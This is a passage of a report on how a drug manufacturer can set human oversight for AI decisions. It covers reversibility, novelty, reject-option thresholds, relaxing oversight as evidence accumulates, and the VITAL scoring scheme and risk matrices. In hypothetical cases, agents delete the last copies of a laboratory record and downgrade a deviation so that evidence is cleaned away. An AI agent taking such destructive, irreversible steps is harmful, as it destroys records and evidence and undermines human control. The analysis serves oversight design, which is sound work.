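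The same reasoning applies to destroying a batch. Suppose early results suggest a 90 per cent chance that a batch is bad. A good batch is worth 200,000 and a bad one nothing. A conclusive test takes a week, and storage for that week costs 5,000. Without the test, the firm would destroy the batch now, because it could not release something so likely to be bad. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the test will show the batch is good, so waiting for the result is worth 20,000 on average, or 15,000 after paying for storage.

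If storage cost 25,000, destroying the batch at once would be better by 5,000. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that the quasi-option value is never negative in this kind of case, but that the benefits of acting now can outweigh it. They also note that Arrow and Fisher never claimed people should avoid every irreversible action.

The argument holds only if the information will arrive whether or not the firm acts. This is true of a test on a held batch, but a firm may have to run a continuous line at a new setting to learn how it behaves there. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the need to act to learn strengthens the case for some action, and give exploratory oil wells as an example. How much action is justified depends on how much the information requires. If ten minutes at the new setting would provide enough data, the firm could run the line for ten minutes and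 divert the tablets, but it would have no reason to run it at that setting for a whole shift.

A more serious objection is that delay can also be irreversible. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) extended the argument to pollution, where failing to act can cause the permanent damage. A polluted lake may never regain its trout, even after the discharges stop. Authorities that control pollution early can stop if they later find the controls unnecessary, so the value of keeping options open here favours acting sooner. Sunstein adds that there may be irreversible risks on every side. For example, using less fossil fuel could mean relying more on nuclear power, which has its own.

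A drug shortage can make the effects of holding a batch irreversible. Suppose an AI holds a batch of an injectable antibiotic when hospitals have 10 days' stock left, and the investigation takes 14 days. The batch turns out to be sound and the firm releases it, but for four days some patients had no antibiotic. The firm should therefore not assume that every hold is safe. It could have the AI check stock levels when it holds a batch, and alert a person immediately if the medicine is scarce.

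Similarly, staff can correct a safety report wrongly labeled "non-serious" at any time, but they can't undo a missed deadline or warn the patients who took the drug in the meantime. Meckstroth warns that AI can delay or misclassify safety information, or lose it in a channel that nobody monitors, such as a chatbot that receives a patient's complaint. Requiring approval before the AI forwards a possible report would add to the delay. It would be safer for the AI to forward the report at once and for a person to remove it later if it doesn't belong.

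### Chains of agent actions

When AI agents take a series of steps, the firm may be able to reverse each step but not their combined result. Suppose an agent that frees up storage space deletes a laboratory's working copy of a chromatograph record because the archive has another. An hour later, a second agent deletes the archive copy because its out-of-date index still lists the working copy. Staff could have restored the record after either deletion alone, but not after both.

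A chain can also become irreversible because people act on one of its steps. At 10 pm, an agent changes the dryer deviation from "major" to "minor". The software then lifts its hold on the dryer, and a scheduling agent books the machine for cleaning. At this point, a specialist could undo all three changes in a few minutes. At 11 pm, the night crew washes the dryer and removes the residue that an investigator would have sampled. Although each agent changed only a database entry that someone can still restore, the evidence is lost.

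*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, argues that rollbacks may not work for agents. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state", and returning to one may be impossible after an agent has taken irreversible actions. An emergency stop requires someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations.

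Article 14 of the Act is based on the assumption that people can stop agents and reverse their actions, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider naive. They discuss speed as a separate problem, since people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and interact with one another. Speed also makes rollback less reliable. If an agent takes 200 steps in the minute before a manager opens the first notification, it may have passed the last safe state before she can respond.

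Their argument is about agents in general, and they don't measure how often rollbacks fail. A drug factory can list many of its irreversible actions in advance, such as shipping a batch, burning it, cleaning equipment that is under investigation, deleting the last copy of a record, and sending information outside the firm. It could require human approval immediately before each of these, even if the agent takes the earlier steps alone.

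The firm also needs to stop other software and staff from acting on an agent's decision while a person can still veto it. If the new deviation class had not taken effect until the specialist's veto window closed the next morning, the dryer would have stayed on hold and the night crew would not have washed it. The firm would have lost a night's use of the dryer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work independently. Delaying only the steps that lead directly to an irreversible action would keep more of that benefit.

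## Novelty

The fourth factor is novelty. A drug factory can't list novel situations in advance, as it can with most of its irreversible actions. A novel case isn't necessarily dangerous, but the firm's test results are poor evidence about it, so nobody can be sure how often the AI will get such cases wrong.

### Four kinds of novelty

The novelty can lie in the case, the product or site, the model, or the regulatory question. Each calls for a different response.

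| What is new | Example for a deviation classifier | How the firm can notice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | A power cut stops the tablet coater halfway through a batch, and the test data included no power cuts | Software checks each input, or a specialist reads the report | Pass this case to a person |
| The product or site | The firm starts making capsules | Staff raise the change before production starts | Test the model on capsule deviations, and have a person approve every output until it passes |
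| The model | The supplier installs a new version | Staff control and check the installed version | Retest the model before relying on it |
| The regulatory question | The firm wants a language model to make a critical decision | Regulatory staff find no settled practice | Ask the regulator, and record the reasoning |

The AI tool underrated deviations at the packaging site even though people were already approving every one, so passing unusual cases to a person would not have protected the site. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the client then tightened its change control, and staff now need a formal change and an assessment before they use the tool at any site missing from its training data.

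A product that is new to the firm may also be new to its reviewers. A specialist who has classified tablet deviations for ten years may not know which capsule faults matter, so her approval is a weaker check than it was for tablets. The firm could ask the scientists who developed the capsule to review the early cases with her.

Model changes are easy to miss because a new version can have the same name and screen. Under the PIC/S draft of Annex 22, firms should have measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. They should also consider retesting the model after any change to the system, the process or the physical objects that the model examines. For example, if a factory bought its vials from a different glassmaker, the inspection model might mistake a harmless reflection for a crack. The firm could decide not to retest, but it would have to justify that decision fully.

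More human review can't resolve a regulatory question, because a regulator may find the practice unacceptable however carefully people check the outputs. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a webinar notice from the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition" and that existing GMP rules are flexible enough for AI. That is probably right for many uses, but it leaves open what evidence an inspector will accept. Regulators are still working this out. Before its June workshop, EMA asked experts how firms should validate adaptive models and how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes.

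While such a question is open, a firm can keep requiring human approval and save every input and output. If an inspector later rejects the practice, staff can find the affected decisions and redo them.

### Formality under ICH Q9(R1)

Under ICH Q9(R1), a risk assessment should become more formal as uncertainty about hazards, harms and the resulting risks increases, as the decision becomes more important to product quality, and as the process or subject becomes more complex.

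Risk assessments range from highly formal to informal. In a highly formal one, according to the European Medicines Agency text, a team from several departments might work through every part of the process, perhaps with an experienced facilitator, and write a separate report. The team would use a recognised tool such as failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each step could fail and the consequences. In an informal one, staff might assess the risk as part of another procedure, without a special team or report.

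Suppose the firm wants to use its deviation classifier at a new packaging site. The decision is important and the firm has no results from the site, so a formal assessment is appropriate. After a year of checked results, the decision is just as important, because a mistake would do as much harm as before, but the uncertainty is lower. The guideline allows simpler ways of making important decisions when uncertainty or complexity is lower, so the firm's experience can justify a less formal assessment.

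The guideline covers how firms assess and manage risks. It doesn't specify how many AI outputs a person must read, so using it to set oversight extends its logic. Under the guideline, a firm also should not use risk management to justify a practice that regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable, so a year of good results would not justify using a classifier in place of a Qualified Person's certification.

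### Passing unfamiliar cases to a person

Exceptions must be recognised before they can be handled. Draft Annex 22 has two controls for recognising them, one on the data going into the model and one on the model's confidence in each answer.

Before testing, a process expert would be responsible for a description of the data the model should expect, including all common and rare variations. The draft's term for this range is "input sample space". Firms would divide it into subgroups where relevant, for instance by site or equipment. Once the model is in use, they would regularly monitor whether incoming data still fell within the range, and define measures of any drift.

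The firm would also log the model's confidence score for each answer during testing, where applicable, and set a threshold so that the model answers only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the firm should consider having the model return "undecided". PIC/S doesn't specify a threshold or what should happen to an undecided case, though sending it to a person is the obvious choice.

Drift monitoring can reveal that capsule deviations have grown from none to 15 per cent of the total, even if the model gives every one a high confidence score. But monitoring reports might be monthly, and an unusual case could be processed between two of them. A firm can prevent this by having its software reject any case from a site, product or machine that isn't on an approved list. This crude check would have stopped the tool at the packaging site on its first day.

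The idea of letting a model abstain is much older than the draft. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he set out the general relation between errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of the reject option, in which the aim is to minimise expected loss.

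The rule follows from comparing two costs. Suppose a wrong classification costs the firm 1,000 and a referral to a specialist costs 50. If the model is 97 per cent likely to be right, accepting its answer costs 30 on average, which is less than a referral. If it is 90 per cent likely to be right, accepting costs 100 and a referral is better. The two costs are equal at 95 per cent, so the firm should refer every case below that.

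The table applies different thresholds to 1,000 deviations. The model would get 40 of them wrong if it handled them all. The figures are invented, and the specialist is assumed to classify every referred case correctly.

| Confidence needed to accept | Cases referred | Errors left | Error rate among accepted cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 4.0% | 40,000 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 2.7% | 28,000 |
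| 90% | 100 | 17 | 1.9% | 22,000 |
| 95% | 200 | 9 | 1.1% | 19,000 |
| 99% | 400 | 3 | 0.5% | 23,000 |

As the threshold rises, each further error takes more referrals to catch. Raising it from 80 to 90 per cent catches one more error for about every seven extra referrals, while raising it from 95 to 99 per cent catches one for every 33. If the specialist gets 2 per cent of referred cases wrong, a referral costs 70 once those errors are included, and the best threshold falls to 93 per cent.

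A single threshold also treats all mistakes as equally costly. If calling a serious deviation "minor" costs 10,000, the firm should accept that label only when the model is at least 99.5 per cent likely to be right. It could accept the label "serious" at much lower confidence.

### Ambiguous cases and novel ones

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous deviation is near the boundary between minor and major, and a specialist can use judgement to classify it. A novel deviation resembles little or none of the model's training data. The specialist may need to investigate it from scratch, and the firm should probably add it to the test data afterwards.

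Conformal prediction can separate the two. It gives a set of plausible labels for a case, rather than a single label, based on how strange each label would look beside past cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn these sets into a rule for abstaining in problems with only two possible labels.

Suppose a firm has 99 past deviations of known class and one new one, and tolerates a 5 per cent error rate. The software first labels the new deviation "minor" and counts how many of the 100 deviations look at least as strange as it does, including itself. If 60 do, "minor" scores 60 per cent and stays in the set of possible labels, because that is above 5 per cent. The software then tries "serious". If only two deviations look at least as strange, that label scores 2 per cent and drops out, leaving only "minor", so the model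 can answer.

A deviation goes to a person if both labels score above 5 per cent or neither does. If both do, the set contains both labels and the case is ambiguous. If neither does, the set is empty, which suggests the deviation resembles nothing in the firm's records.

In the strongest version of the method, the true label is in the set exactly 95 per cent of the time, whatever model the firm uses and however its data are distributed. But the guarantee covers all the sets together, and a set with both labels can never be wrong. If half the cases get both labels and none get an empty set, all the errors fall in the other half, so the answers the firm accepts are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used different and incorrect formulas for this error rate. A firm that buys such a tool should therefore ask for the error rate among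 accepted answers.

The guarantee also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Deviations from a new site break this assumption because they all arrive after the old site's and may follow a different pattern. Many may still produce empty sets, but the firm can't rely on that.

### Confident and wrong

Confidence thresholds have a serious weakness, because a model can be very confident about an input unlike any in its training data. Suppose a simple model sorts granules into "overdried" and "acceptable", and all its training data had between 1 and 4 per cent moisture. At 2 per cent it gives even odds, and each extra percentage point multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by 20. Its confidence is therefore about 95 per cent at 3 per cent moisture, and at 9 per cent the odds of "acceptable" are more than a billion to one. Granules that wet may be impossible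 to press, or the sensor may have failed, but the model has no label for either problem and would never refer the case for human review. A fixed limit on the moisture reading would catch it.

Even on familiar inputs, the threshold works well only if the confidence scores are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which may help if a model is overconfident only when it labels a case "minor". Separate thresholds can't help much with a kind of case that was absent when the firm set them.

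Drapeau argues that the draft's confidence thresholds don't suit language models, because a language model's probabilities estimate which words are likely to come next, not whether a statement is true. A 97 per cent probability for the word "minor" may reflect how such reports usually read, and a model that writes "I am 97 per cent confident" produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text. The argument is based on how the models work rather than on an experiment, so it doesn't show how large the error would be in a factory.

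A firm can test for itself whether a language model's stated confidence falls on unfamiliar cases. It could give the model 200 deviations whose correct class is known, half of them from a site or product the model wasn't set up for, and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. If its stated confidence is 95 per cent on both halves but it classifies only 70 per cent of the unfamiliar deviations correctly, that confidence is useless for detecting novelty. Asking the same question ten times and counting the matching answers may expose some guesses, but it would miss a mistake the model makes every time.

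### Relaxing oversight as evidence accumulates

After people have checked hundreds of an AI's decisions, the firm has evidence about cases that were once unfamiliar and may be able to reduce human oversight.

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society. Its companion volume on AI agents recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents demonstrate reliability, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers would use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax them. The proposal gives no figure for how much reliability is enough, and it concerns agents in general rather than their use in medicines.

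If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the error rate at which this chance is 5 per cent, which is about 3/n. After 300 decisions without an error, the bound is about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. At 1,000 deviations a year, it takes three years to reach 3,000 decisions.

The 3/n rule assumes that decisions are independent and have the same chance of error, and that future cases will resemble past ones. Ten deviations caused by one broken sensor, for example, are not independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) disputes, as its title indicates, that a Bayesian assessment needs independence, but the 3/n rule does need it.

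A clean record is also useful only if someone could have seen any errors. If reviewers notice only half of them, a clean record of 300 decisions supports an upper bound of 2 per cent on the error rate, instead of 1 per cent. If reviewers approved everything without reading it, the record provides no evidence about the error rate. The firm needs an independent check of at least a random sample, preferably by people who haven't seen the model's answer.

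Evidence about rare cases accumulates slowly. If 5 per cent of deviations are serious, a record of 300 deviations classified without error includes only about 15 serious ones, and the model could still misclassify up to 18 per cent of serious deviations. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the firm would need an error-free record on about 300 serious deviations, which would take six years at 1,000 deviations a year. The firm could relax oversight of "serious" labels long before it relaxed oversight of "minor" ones, since the dangerous mistakes are all serious deviations labelled "minor".

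A record with one error can still support a claim of 1 per cent, but the bound is then about 4.7/n, so the firm needs roughly 470 decisions instead of 300. The firm shouldn't restart the count after each error and wait for 300 clean decisions in a row, because a model that is wrong once in every 100 decisions will produce such a run after about 1,900 decisions on average, without having improved.

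### When the record no longer applies

A record of 3,000 clean decisions applies to the model that made them and the kind of case it handled. An update can correct old mistakes and introduce new ones, so the firm can't assume the old version's record holds for the new version. Software researchers have studied this problem as that of replacing a system with one "thought to be better".

The firm can reuse its 3,000 stored cases by running the new version on them and having people examine every answer that has changed. If only 12 have, the review takes an afternoon. The comparison is fair only if the developers didn't use those cases to build the update, and it doesn't test new kinds of case. Medical device makers can have some model changes approved in advance, but the draft of Annex 22 has no such arrangement.

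Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a firm can collect on each version of a model. If a supplier changes the model every six months and the firm handles 500 deviations in that time, it cannot establish a bound below 0.6 per cent for any version from live use alone. A firm that needs 0.1 per cent has to freeze the model for longer, test each version on many more stored cases, or keep a person involved.

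A new product voids the record only for that product. If a firm that makes tablets starts making capsules, its tablet results still hold, so it can go back to human approval for capsules alone.

Before the firm relaxes oversight, it should decide which events will restore it, because a backlog could later become a reason to delay. ICH Q9(R1) provides for reviewing a risk decision after planned events, such as audits and process changes, and unplanned ones, such as recalls. Similar events could trigger closer oversight of an AI decision.

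| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a change to the instructions or software around it | A person approves every output until the new version passes its tests |
| A new product, site or machine | A person approves every output for that product, site or machine |
| Incoming data drift outside the described range | Cases outside the range go to a person while staff look for the cause |
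| The model makes a serious error with high confidence | A person approves every output of that type, because the threshold would not have caught the error |
| Referrals or corrections rise sharply | Staff check a larger sample and look for the cause |
| Sample checks lapse | A person approves every output until the checks resume |

Tightening oversight should take effect immediately, without a committee, while relaxing it should go through change control. Returning to human approval unnecessarily adds some hours of review, but a delay in returning to it may let the same error pass several more times.

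Closer oversight also requires enough specialists. If the firm refers 200 of its 1,000 yearly deviations to specialists and reassigns the rest of the team, returning to human approval for every deviation would give the remaining specialists five times as many cases. They may also be out of practice with ordinary deviations, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. To maintain their skills, the firm could have each specialist classify a few routine deviations every week without seeing the AI's answer. The same cases could serve as the sample checks.

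## Combining the factors to set a level

After rating a decision on all four factors, a firm needs a rule for combining the ratings into one level of oversight, because the ratings often conflict. It can multiply the scores, look up the level in a matrix, or let the worst rating set a minimum level.

The three methods can give different answers. Suppose an assessor scores each of four factors from 1 to 3, with 3 the worst. Deleting the last copy of a laboratory record scores 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else, so its product is 3. A second decision scores 2 on three factors and 1 on the fourth, so its product is 8. Multiplication therefore ranks the second decision as riskier, while a worst-factor rule ranks the deletion as riskier. A matrix could produce either ranking, depending on what its designers put in the cells.

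### How VITAL scores risk

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, multiply scores to grade AI agents in drug development and clinical trials. The team, from AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the University of California, Irvine, and IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, reviewed 113 sources and interviewed 18 experts before settling on the scheme.

An assessor starts by placing the agent on a ladder of ten steps. Half-steps are allowed for an agent that falls between two descriptions.

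| Step | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches the text of a trial protocol |
| 2 | Summarises | Extracts the schedule of patient visits |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Notes that a trial has many procedures |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Classes feasibility by set thresholds |
| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Ranks possible outcome measures |
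| 6 | Recommends in the light of changing context | Ranks trial sites by staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Drafts responses to open findings and tracks them to closure |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Divides monitoring effort between cost, speed and risk |
| 10 | Changes its own behaviour over time | Updates its own scoring rules |

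The step number is the base risk, A. The assessor multiplies it by three further values to get the overall score, R:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Value | Reversibility | Transparency | Patient impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Easy to reverse | Transparent | None plausible |
| 1.25 | Partly reversible | Partly explainable | Indirect |
| 1.5 | Difficult to reverse | Hard to explain or contest | Affects who can join a trial |
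| 3.0 | Not used | Not used | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is Low, 5 to just under 10 is Moderate, 10 to just under 20 is High, 20 to just under 35 is Very High, and above 35 is Critical. Floor rules then raise some of these classes. A patient-impact value of 1.5 makes the use at least High, and a value of 3 makes it at least Very High. If the value is 3 and the agent is at step 7 or above, the use is Critical.

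One worked example describes a system AstraZeneca built to study how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. A planning component breaks a research question into steps, and other components select patient records, run the statistics and write a report. People approve the question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. The system can read the source data but not change it.

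The agent plans and acts towards a goal, so it starts at step 8. Staff can reject and rerun its analyses, and they can reconstruct how it reached them, so reversibility and transparency are both 1. Patient impact is 1.25 because the results may indirectly influence which trials the company runs. The score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, or "High".

### What the score decides

The class determines how much validation, documentation and monitoring the system needs, and which changes should trigger new validation. It does not set an oversight level, so a firm with a High score still has to decide whether a person should approve each output, hold a veto or see only the exceptions.

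Burugupalli and colleagues score the risk before they count any controls, including human review, so the four approvals in the disease study do not lower its score of 10. The firm can assess the remaining risk separately once the controls are in place. This order is sensible because otherwise a firm could lower its score by adding an approver who never catches anything. Burugupalli and colleagues also want firms to test whether reviewers have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

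The starting step should likewise reflect what an agent could do if its controls failed. Suppose a firm tells an agent only to recommend deviation classes but gives it a password that lets it change batch records. That access puts the agent at step 7 or higher, even though its instructions alone would put it at step 5.

VITAL has no multiplier for novelty. The deviation tool that went wrong at the packaging site would have scored the same on its first day there as at the sterile site that supplied its training data. The scheme does require new validation after material changes to the data sources, the model or the intended use, which addresses some kinds of novelty, but only if someone recognises the change.

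### Testing the arithmetic

The values in VITAL are illustrative. Burugupalli and colleagues chose them to spread different uses across the classes, and they expect each organisation to adjust them. A small adjustment can change the class when a score is near a boundary. If an assessor puts the disease-study system half a step lower, the score becomes 7.5 × 1.25 = 9.375, and "High" becomes "Moderate". The assessor might argue that the system falls between carrying out pre-approved actions and pursuing a goal, since people approve its analysis plan. The counterargument is that those approvals are controls and should not count yet, but the ladder's wording does not rule out the assessor's reading.

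A similar test in the paper changes the multipliers but keeps the steps the same. The smaller set replaces 1.25 with 1.1, 1.5 with 1.25, and 3 with 2.

| Use | Original score | Score with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9, Moderate | 6.1, Moderate |
| Studying a disease and its treatment | 10.0, High | 8.8, Moderate |
| Rescuing slow recruitment | 11.7, High | 8.0, Moderate |
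| Comparing trial designs | 30.4, Very High | 17.6, High |

Three of the four uses drop a class, and the two in the middle swap places. A set of slightly larger multipliers changes no class. The scheme can apparently identify the least and most risky of these uses, but the evidence a firm has to collect for the others depends on numbers that nobody has derived from data.

The floor rules correct a different problem, which is that multiplication can give a dangerous use a low score. For example, a tool that looks up dosing instructions for a nurse only retrieves information, so it starts at step 1. With direct patient impact, it scores 1 × 3 = 3, or "Low". But a wrong dose can kill, even if the tool only looked it up, so the floor rule overrides the score and sets the level to "Very High".

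This happens almost every time direct care or a safety-critical action is involved, so in practice VITAL is a worst-factor rule for the most dangerous uses. The class is Very High at steps 1 to 5 and Critical at steps 7 to 10, whatever the other multipliers are. The other multipliers change the class only around step 6, where the worst values for both reversibility and transparency raise it from Very High to Critical.

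Irreversibility has no such floor. An agent that permanently deletes laboratory records within a pre-approved scope scores 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 if its actions are transparent and have no plausible effect on patients. That is barely more than the 10 for a system that can only read data. Reversibility can raise a score by at most half, while the ladder can raise it tenfold. There may be good reasons to give autonomy so much more weight, but the paper gives none.

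A drug factory would also have trouble with the patient-impact scale, which fits clinical trials better than manufacturing. For example, a transparent tool that recommends releasing a batch starts at step 5, and release is difficult to reverse. An assessor who considers the effect on patients indirect gets 5 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 9.375, or Moderate. One who considers release a safety-critical action gets 5 × 1.5 × 3 = 22.5, or Very High. The higher value is easier to defend, because laboratory tests and human approval make the effect indirect, and those are controls. The factory should still define the scale for its own decisions before anyone uses it.

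Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the factors may interact in ways that fixed multipliers miss. Poor transparency, for example, may matter more when an action is hard to reverse. Nobody yet knows how consistent the scores are, but the researchers plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation on three to five systems, which may measure how often independent assessors choose the same class.

### The case against multiplying scores

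Engineers have argued about this kind of arithmetic for decades, mostly in connection with failure mode and effects analysis, where an assessor typically scores severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies them to get a risk priority number. According to *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018), a priority number of 120 can arise in 24 ways. In a drug factory, a contaminated injection that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 6, and a scuffed carton that nobody notices might reach the same total with 2 × 6 × 10.

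The scores are ordinal, so they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication is undefined for such numbers. Step 8 on VITAL's ladder is higher than step 4, but there is no reason to think it is exactly twice as risky.

Even the choice of numbers for a scale can change which risk ranks first. Krisper lists several ways to number a five-point scale, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which both keep the points in the same order. Suppose one error has the highest severity and the lowest probability, while another has the middle severity and the second-lowest probability. Multiplying severity by probability gives 5 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 2 = 6 with the first numbering, but 16 × 1 = 16 and 4 × 2 = 8 with the second. The order reverses, although the assessor's opinion of each error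 has not changed.

A matrix avoids the multiplication but can still rank risks wrongly. Krisper repeats an example about fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the small spills have negligible severity, so their risk is "medium", while the weekly spill's is "high". The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the weekly spill.

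The example comes from Louis Anthony Cox, whose *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can do worse than chance when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, which is roughly the pattern of deviations in a drug factory. Scenarios with the same score can also have very different risks. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, describes some that differ by a factor of almost one thousand.

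### What scores are still good for

People who use scores usually reply that having no scheme is worse, because one manager might require approval for every deviation and another for none, and neither would have to explain why. A score leaves a record that an inspector can question. If an assessor gave reversibility a 1, the inspector can ask whether the decision can still be reversed after the night crew cleans the equipment.

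*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses priority numbers to compare ways of checking a patient's treatment plan in proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment. It accepts the main objections to these numbers, including that experienced assessors' scores have varied by a factor of ten. Experts from five centres scored the same list of failures, first with no check in place and then with each kind of check. The comparison requires consistent scoring, and the subcommittee draws conclusions only from broad patterns. It rejects using the numbers as absolute measures of risk or to set fixed thresholds that apply everywhere.

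A drug firm could use scores in the same way, for example to compare a deviation classifier with and without a second reviewer. VITAL's classes are harder to justify this way because they depend on fixed thresholds. Letting each organisation set its own thresholds makes them less arbitrary, but a case scoring 9.375 is still practically the same as one scoring 10, even if a threshold separates them.

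Scores have also not been shown to make judgements consistent. Cox found little rigorous research into whether matrices improve decisions, and he warned that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Scores help by making such disagreements visible, but only if two people score the case separately. The proton therapy subcommittee recommends anonymous scoring with a moderator.

Krisper would prefer to replace ordinal scales with estimates of real quantities, such as how often an error happens and how much it costs, with a range for each. The expected-loss formula for veto windows is a simple version of this. A firm can use it for vial inspection, where it can measure the error rates, but it will have much less data to put into the formula in the first month of using a new deviation tool.

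For such tools, scores are reasonable for recording judgements and sorting the obvious cases. The firm should then check the rest by lowering each input one step at a time. In VITAL's four examples, this can move the disease study and the recruitment system down to Moderate, but the other two stay in their classes. A firm shouldn't use the score to decide a case when such a small change can alter its class.

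### A matrix that leads to an oversight level

Unlike VITAL, the matrix that Kandikatla and Radeljić proposed in 2025 assigns a form of human oversight. It uses the same two ratings as the FDA's draft guidance, model influence and decision consequence. Each can be low, medium or high, and the two have equal weight.

| Overall risk | Ratings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| High | Both ratings are high |
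| Medium-high | One is high and the other is medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other is low |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other is low |
| Low | Both ratings are low |

High risk calls for human-in-command, medium to medium-high risk for human-in-the-loop, and "low- to medium-risk applications" for human-on-the-loop. Medium risk, which fills three of the matrix's nine cells, could therefore fall under either of the last two.

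The paper applies the matrix to three cases. A model that recommends whether a bank should approve a loan has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer is in command. A model that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequence, so teachers review its predictions before acting. A hospital scheduling system has medium influence and low consequence, so staff monitor it and step in when something looks wrong.

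Kandikatla and Radeljić order the three forms this way because they think people should keep more authority as the stakes rise. When the stakes are highest, the AI only supports a person who holds primary authority. When they are moderate, the AI can do more of the work, but a person validates its output before anyone acts on it. When they are lowest, monitoring is enough, and reviewing every case would waste time.

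The order of the levels depends on what "command" means. In the loan example, the officer decides each application and can also pause the model if it proves biased, which is stricter than human approval alone. But the paper also describes human-in-command as governance-level authority over a system's objectives, which a hospital needs over its scheduling system too. That kind of authority makes more sense as a requirement for every AI system than as the highest level of oversight.

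The paper applies the distinction inconsistently. It says in its general discussion that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop, but its worked example puts a human in command, so a bank that followed the paper could choose either.

A more serious weakness is that the matrix doesn't account for whether a decision can be reversed or how much harm waiting could cause. Kandikatla and Radeljić would keep a person in the loop or in command for decisions to shut down production, because of the consequences for operations. But the continuous line that makes 100,000 tablets an hour could turn out about 17,000 more faulty tablets during a ten-minute wait for approval. It would usually be safer to let the AI stop the line at once and have a person approve the restart. Kandikatla and Radeljić recognise that review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, but their matrix assigns the same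 level of oversight whether or not there is time to review.

A firm could add the missing factors to the table, but four factors with three ratings each would need 81 cells, and few firms would have enough experience to justify each one. Setting each cell separately would at least let the firm require strict oversight for every irreversible case, which fixed multipliers don't allow.

### Letting the worst factor decide

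A worst-factor rule does not need a table of that size. Each factor rules out the levels that would be unsafe or unlawful, and the firm chooses the least demanding level that remains. Good ratings on other factors cannot restore a level that one factor has ruled out. For example, if a missing certification rules out a level, the firm cannot use that level even when the decision is fully reversible.

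It is practical for a firm to apply the law first. If a rule reserves the decision for a person, the firm can exclude any level at which the AI's action takes effect without that person. The firm then considers reversibility and the effect on quality together, because an error is most dangerous when it is both harmful and hard to undo. Novelty comes last because it changes most often. The firm may temporarily require human approval for a new site or model version, then return to the level the other factors allow once it has enough evidence.

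The rule has two drawbacks. If assessors are cautious about every factor, nearly every decision will need human approval, and reviewers will have less time for the dangerous ones. The rule also ignores problems that add up. For example, an investigation might concern tablets already on sale, use a new test method and begin just before a long weekend. These facts might not require approval individually, but together they probably should. A firm can deal with this by requiring a person to approve any case with two or more factors close to their limits.

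### Levels for the four batch decisions

The table applies the rule to the four decisions about the batch of tablets as an example. A real firm would need its own data on each decision.

| Decision | Legal reservation | Reversibility | Effect on quality | Novelty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a passing suitability test | None for the pass itself, but a second person must review the record | Good: staff can set the data aside and repeat the run | Indirect: the second reviewer may catch an error | Low: the limits are fixed and the method is familiar | Exception handling, with every failure going to a person |
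| Classifying a deviation | The firm must justify the deviation, but its own procedure sets the class | Mixed: relabelling is easy, but cleaning can destroy evidence | Sometimes direct: a wrong "minor" can end the search for a fault | Often high: deviations vary widely | Human approval for "minor", and a veto window for higher classes |
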